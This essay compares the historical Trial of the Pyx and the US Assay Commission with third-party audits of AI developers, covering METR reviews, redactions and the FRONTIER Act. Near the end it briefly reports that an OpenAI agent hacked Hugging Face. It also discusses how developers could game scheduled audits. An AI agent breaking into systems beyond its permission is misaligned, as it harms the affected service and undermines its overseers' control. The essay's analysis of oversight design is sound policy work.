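The Newton Project's *At the Tryall of the Pix* is an eyewitness account by Peter Le Neve, a deputy chamberlain of the Exchequer. The trial began on 31 July 1707, three days after the date the Mint had given the Norwich wardens. Members of the Privy Council met at about ten in the morning in a parlour at the Exchequer. Le Neve laid the trial plates on the table, and the three Mint officers unlocked the Pyx with their separate keys and emptied out the coins. An official called the jurors' names from a writ, and the lords could fine anyone absent without a good excuse. The Lord Chancellor then gave the jury its charge.

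The Lord Chancellor had particularly cautioned the jurors to find how far the coins departed from the standard in weight, fineness and number, so a bare "pass" would not have satisfied him. The jurors withdrew to another room, and Newton, the Warden and the Comptroller sat with them. The furnace soon set fire to part of the roof, and the water used to put out the fire ruined the furnace. Newton, the foreman and two others had to go to the Lord Chancellor at dinner to ask whether the jury could finish at Goldsmiths' Hall. The jurors started again at six the next morning and delivered the verdict that afternoon.

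According to a note on procedure transcribed by The Newton Project, the Lord Chancellor told jurors that the test was "a business of very publick concern". He set a time and place for the verdict before he left, and the Remembrancer's deputy read it out.

The modern trial is similar. According to the Royal Mint Museum, the King's Remembrancer, a senior judge, swears in a jury of freemen of the Goldsmiths' Company and presides under directions from the Treasury. The Chancellor of the Exchequer is now Master of the Mint, so a senior minister is formally responsible for the coins, though a deputy runs the Mint. The Goldsmiths' Company's *The Trial of the Pyx* says the boxes normally hold more than 50,000 coins. The jurors count and weigh them, and the London assay office has two months to test a selection before the court meets again to hear the verdict.

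The Goldsmiths' Company dates the first recorded public trial to 1248, while the Royal Mint Museum traces the Trial of the Pyx back to at least 1282. The two dates seem to refer to different things. *Gold standard* (Grice, 2016) quotes Henry III's writ of 1248, which had twelve citizens and twelve goldsmiths examine "both the old and new money" and consider how to improve it. The passage describes an inquiry into the state of the currency and mentions no box of samples, whereas the museum's date is for the procedure named after that box. Non-goldsmiths sat on the juries until 1580, when Elizabeth I gave the Goldsmiths' Company sole responsibility.

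### A jury of enquiry

Newton explained the jury's purpose in *A Memoriall concerning the Trial of the monies in the Pix*. He called it a jury "of enquiry not of Iudgment". Its members were to weigh and assay the coins and report "the bare matter of fact", without hearing witnesses or debating anyone's guilt. According to the Newton Project's catalogue note, he may have written this after a dispute with the goldsmiths at the 1701 trial, which would place it before his quarrel over the 1707 plate.

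Newton reasoned that the trial carried out a contract. The Master had agreed to let the King's appointees have his coins tested, and the King had agreed that they would do it in the Master's presence. If the coins were slightly short but within the remedy, the Master owed the King the difference. Once they settled, the Master received a formal discharge for everything he had coined up to that day. If the coins were outside the remedy, the King could fine him as he pleased.

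Newton therefore thought that the jurors could not send the Mint's officers out of the room. He also argued that a verdict would carry more weight if the jurors had to repeat their assays until the officers were satisfied too. He saw no danger of undue influence, because the officers could only point out when a measurement had been made badly. A private trial, he thought, would leave the Mint at the mercy of the goldsmiths, to be "secretly swayd and Governed by their interest".

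Attendance protects against mistakes that nobody could detect from the verdict, such as overheating the furnace or picking up the wrong weight. But Newton was too confident that attending carried no risk. An assay involves small decisions about heat and acid, and a craftsman might make them differently with the Master of the Mint sitting beside him. The right to attend was also hard to enforce, since Newton was apparently thrown out in 1710 for complaining.

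The right to a retest is riskier, because usually only the party who dislikes a result will ask for one. Gold whose true fineness is below the limit by one standard deviation of a single assay has a 16% chance of passing one test. If the Master can demand up to four repeats and stop at the first pass, the chance rises to 58%. If the jury averages all five assays, the chance is only about 1%. Retests are therefore fairly safe as long as every result counts, including the one that prompted the complaint.

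METR did something similar with a reply from Anthropic in May 2026. METR (2026) had found that the evidence in a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the section's conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Anthropic planned corrections, so METR wrote an updated review, but it published both reviews and recommended the original to readers, so Anthropic could improve its report without erasing METR's opinion of the first version.

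In other cases the company has had much more than a right of reply. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a reader who sees only published reviews cannot know whether a company has vetoed others.

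The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an IVO to send each assessment to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not veto it. The developer could still dispute a finding, but the government would already have the report unless the IVO had shown the developer a draft first.

### When a trial becomes a ceremony

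The Royal Mint tests its own coins continually during production, so the Pyx jury mostly repeats that work. Grice calls the modern trial "more akin to quality control". In 2016, the Chancellor and 200 other guests attended the verdict and a lunch. The United States had a similar institution for almost two centuries before abolishing it.

Congress authorised the Assay Commission in 1792, modelling it on the Trial of the Pyx. Its original members included the Chief Justice and the Secretary of the Treasury, and Mint officers responsible for a shortfall of more than one part in 144 automatically lost their posts. Congress later weakened both the penalty and the membership. In 1834 it let the President decide whether the officers kept their posts, and from 1837 presidents could appoint members of the public. By the 1950s coin collectors were competing for these seats, partly because each commissioner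 received a medal.

The commission did catch some faults. BellaOnline's *The Assay Commission* describes the most famous, from 1881, when members found that the Carson City Mint had struck about 3,000 silver dollars at 892 parts per thousand instead of 900. It is unclear whether the Mint recovered them. At 412.5 grains a dollar, the whole batch was short by only about 21 troy ounces of silver. Another dollar, dated 1884, was 1.51 grains light when the tolerance was 1.50. A find in 1921 was probably more useful, because it exposed a failure in the Mint's routine. Some coins from Denver were too fine, and investigators learned that workers had used rejected ingots that they should have melted down. The error cost the public nothing, but the same failure could also have produced coins below the standard.

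By 1971 the commission had no silver to test, because the Mint had stopped making silver coins for circulation. Numismatic News' *Assay Commission abolished 1977* reports that President Carter refused to appoint any public members in 1977, and only officials attended from then on. Carter thought the Mint's internal checks were enough and the commission's $2,500 budget was a poor use of public money. A 1979 review put the true cost at about $20,000 a year and suggested that vending machine makers tested coins better. Carter signed the abolition in March 1980 and gave the end of gold and silver coinage as the reason.

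Charles Logan, a coin collector, made a more serious complaint in 1979. At the 1974 meeting, the commissioners had found a dollar that was 15 grains light, consulted the rules and decided that it barely passed. Logan thought they weren't sure how to do the job and didn't want to report a fault. Even if they had reported one, he added, little would have happened beyond greater care at the Mint.

Logan's criticisms are a better guide to when a trial has become a ceremony than the medals or the lunch. An elaborate public occasion can help, since everybody notices if it doesn't take place. The trial loses its purpose when the testers would rather not find anything, or when nobody would act if they did. The British trial does better on the first point because a professional laboratory does the assays. It also still covers gold and platinum coins, whose buyers care what is in them. It is weaker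 on the second point because the law sets no penalty for a bad verdict. A long run of passes might mean that the Mint is excellent or that the jury would miss a bad coin. The jury could find out which by having somebody secretly add a few bad coins to the boxes.

Carter's argument that internal checks are enough was reasonable for copper-nickel quarters, but it would be weaker if AI developers used it. The Mint had almost nothing to gain by debasing the coins, and any vending machine could reject a bad one. A frontier developer has a great deal to gain from a lenient test, and its customers have no similarly simple way to check its models.

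### Who sees the evidence

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was a serious investigation, but there is little public record of it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR used internal data supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up probably came from AI.

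Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR quotes the company's reason for cutting most of the key evidence, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

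Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because METR was studying what makes AI research go faster, and it is hard to publish detailed evidence about that without helping others speed it up. The same redactions could also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which redactions served which purpose. Anthropic itself gave both kinds of reason in October, saying that some safety information was commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Mint masters had no such argument for secrecy, because publishing the weight of their guineas would not have helped a rival mint.

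The missing evidence matters more because the estimate is so uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and METR's staff did not entirely agree. An outsider who could see the evidence might reasonably prefer a figure near either end. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

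The public version of an earlier Anthropic report left out important detail from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would not have guessed how close it was to two. Printing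 the number with its margin of error would have avoided this.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators show their evidence, other scientists can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and companies gain less by hiring a friendly evaluator. She concedes that trade secrets will always limit how much can be published.

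Cotra also wants competitors to learn from one another's safety work through these reports, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. This partly conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because a finding that helps a rival make its models safer may also help it make them faster. But many findings are mainly safety information, such as the share of bad behaviour that a monitoring system misses, or mainly commercial secrets, such as how a company divides its computing power between stages of training. An evaluator could sort the evidence into these two groups before the developer redacts anything, and the developer would then have to justify removing any of the safety information.

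Another partial remedy is to have somebody compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a report. Anthropic gave METR both drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so an outsider at least knew what the public was missing. When a company redacts the evaluator's own report, someone other than the evaluator has to make the comparison.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO assessment. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its safeguards, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and would have to describe and justify its redactions. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the full text. If either of them, or a participating state attorney general, thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary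 would have to review it within 30 days.

"Trade secrets" could probably cover most of what Anthropic removed in November, so the bill might not have made METR's report much fuller. Journalists and other evaluators could not ask for a review, and they could not use freedom of information requests to get the assessment reports the government held. The developer would write the public summary. The jury at the Pyx delivered its own verdict, and the IVO could likewise write the summary at almost no extra cost. Redactions could also expire after a few years, when the secrets had lost most of their value but outsiders could still check how well the evaluator had reasoned.

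### Half-yearly audits and fortnightly releases

The 1707 trial covered six years of coinage and the 1716 trial 13 months. AI developers could not wait that long between tests. Suppose a developer releases four models in seven weeks. At that pace, a half-yearly assessment would have to cover about 15 new models and a yearly one about 30. If an evaluator spent 11 weeks on one model, the developer would release another six in that time, so nobody could test every release that thoroughly.

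METR (2025) planned instead to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals. Its pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered four companies and stated the period assessed, from 16 February to 16 March. Newton's discharge likewise applied only up to the day of the trial. But it also protected the Master from any further examination of those coins, which would be a bad rule for AI because some faults take months to appear.

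Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that learned an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. But the bill's publication rule covers only the regular assessments, not these supplemental reports. The public could go on reading a favourable verdict for months after the government learned it was wrong.

Choosing between fixed and surprise tests involves a trade-off. The table assumes two checks a year and a fault that appears at a random time and remains until somebody looks for it.

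| When the checks happen | Average wait before a check | What the developer knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, six months apart | 3 months | Every date |
| One random day in each half-year | 3.5 months | After a check, that no other will come in that half-year |
| Completely random days | 6 months | Nothing |

Completely random checks take longer on average to catch a problem, because they sometimes fall close together and leave long gaps. Fixed dates are therefore best for catching honest mistakes. But a developer that can tidy up before a known date may never be caught, however short the average wait. Checking on one random day in each half-year adds only about two weeks to that wait and removes most of the warning. The Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time could cover the rest of the half-year after each check.

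An evaluator with continuous access doesn't face this wait, although somebody still has to notice the fault. It also has no natural moment to give a verdict. It can keep waiting for another month of data on a worrying trend, especially if its staff work alongside the people the trend would embarrass. The bill would let an IVO decide how often to report, with a maximum gap of six months.

Tests triggered by an incident benefit from a definite question. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, METR investigated, and Cotra thinks its report gave readers enough evidence to interpret the events about as well as she could. But the harm has already happened by then. These tests also depend on somebody reporting the incident, and a developer that reports one invites an investigation. The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with a penalty of up to $1 million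 for each day of delay. A moderately thorough audit costs at least $1 million, so the penalty would exceed that cost within days if someone found out about the incident.

The test and the verdict can follow different timetables. A surprise test is useful, but the verdict is better given on a fixed date, because outsiders will then notice if it is late. The Royal Mint sets coins aside throughout the year, and the public knows that the court will meet at Goldsmiths' Hall to hear the result.
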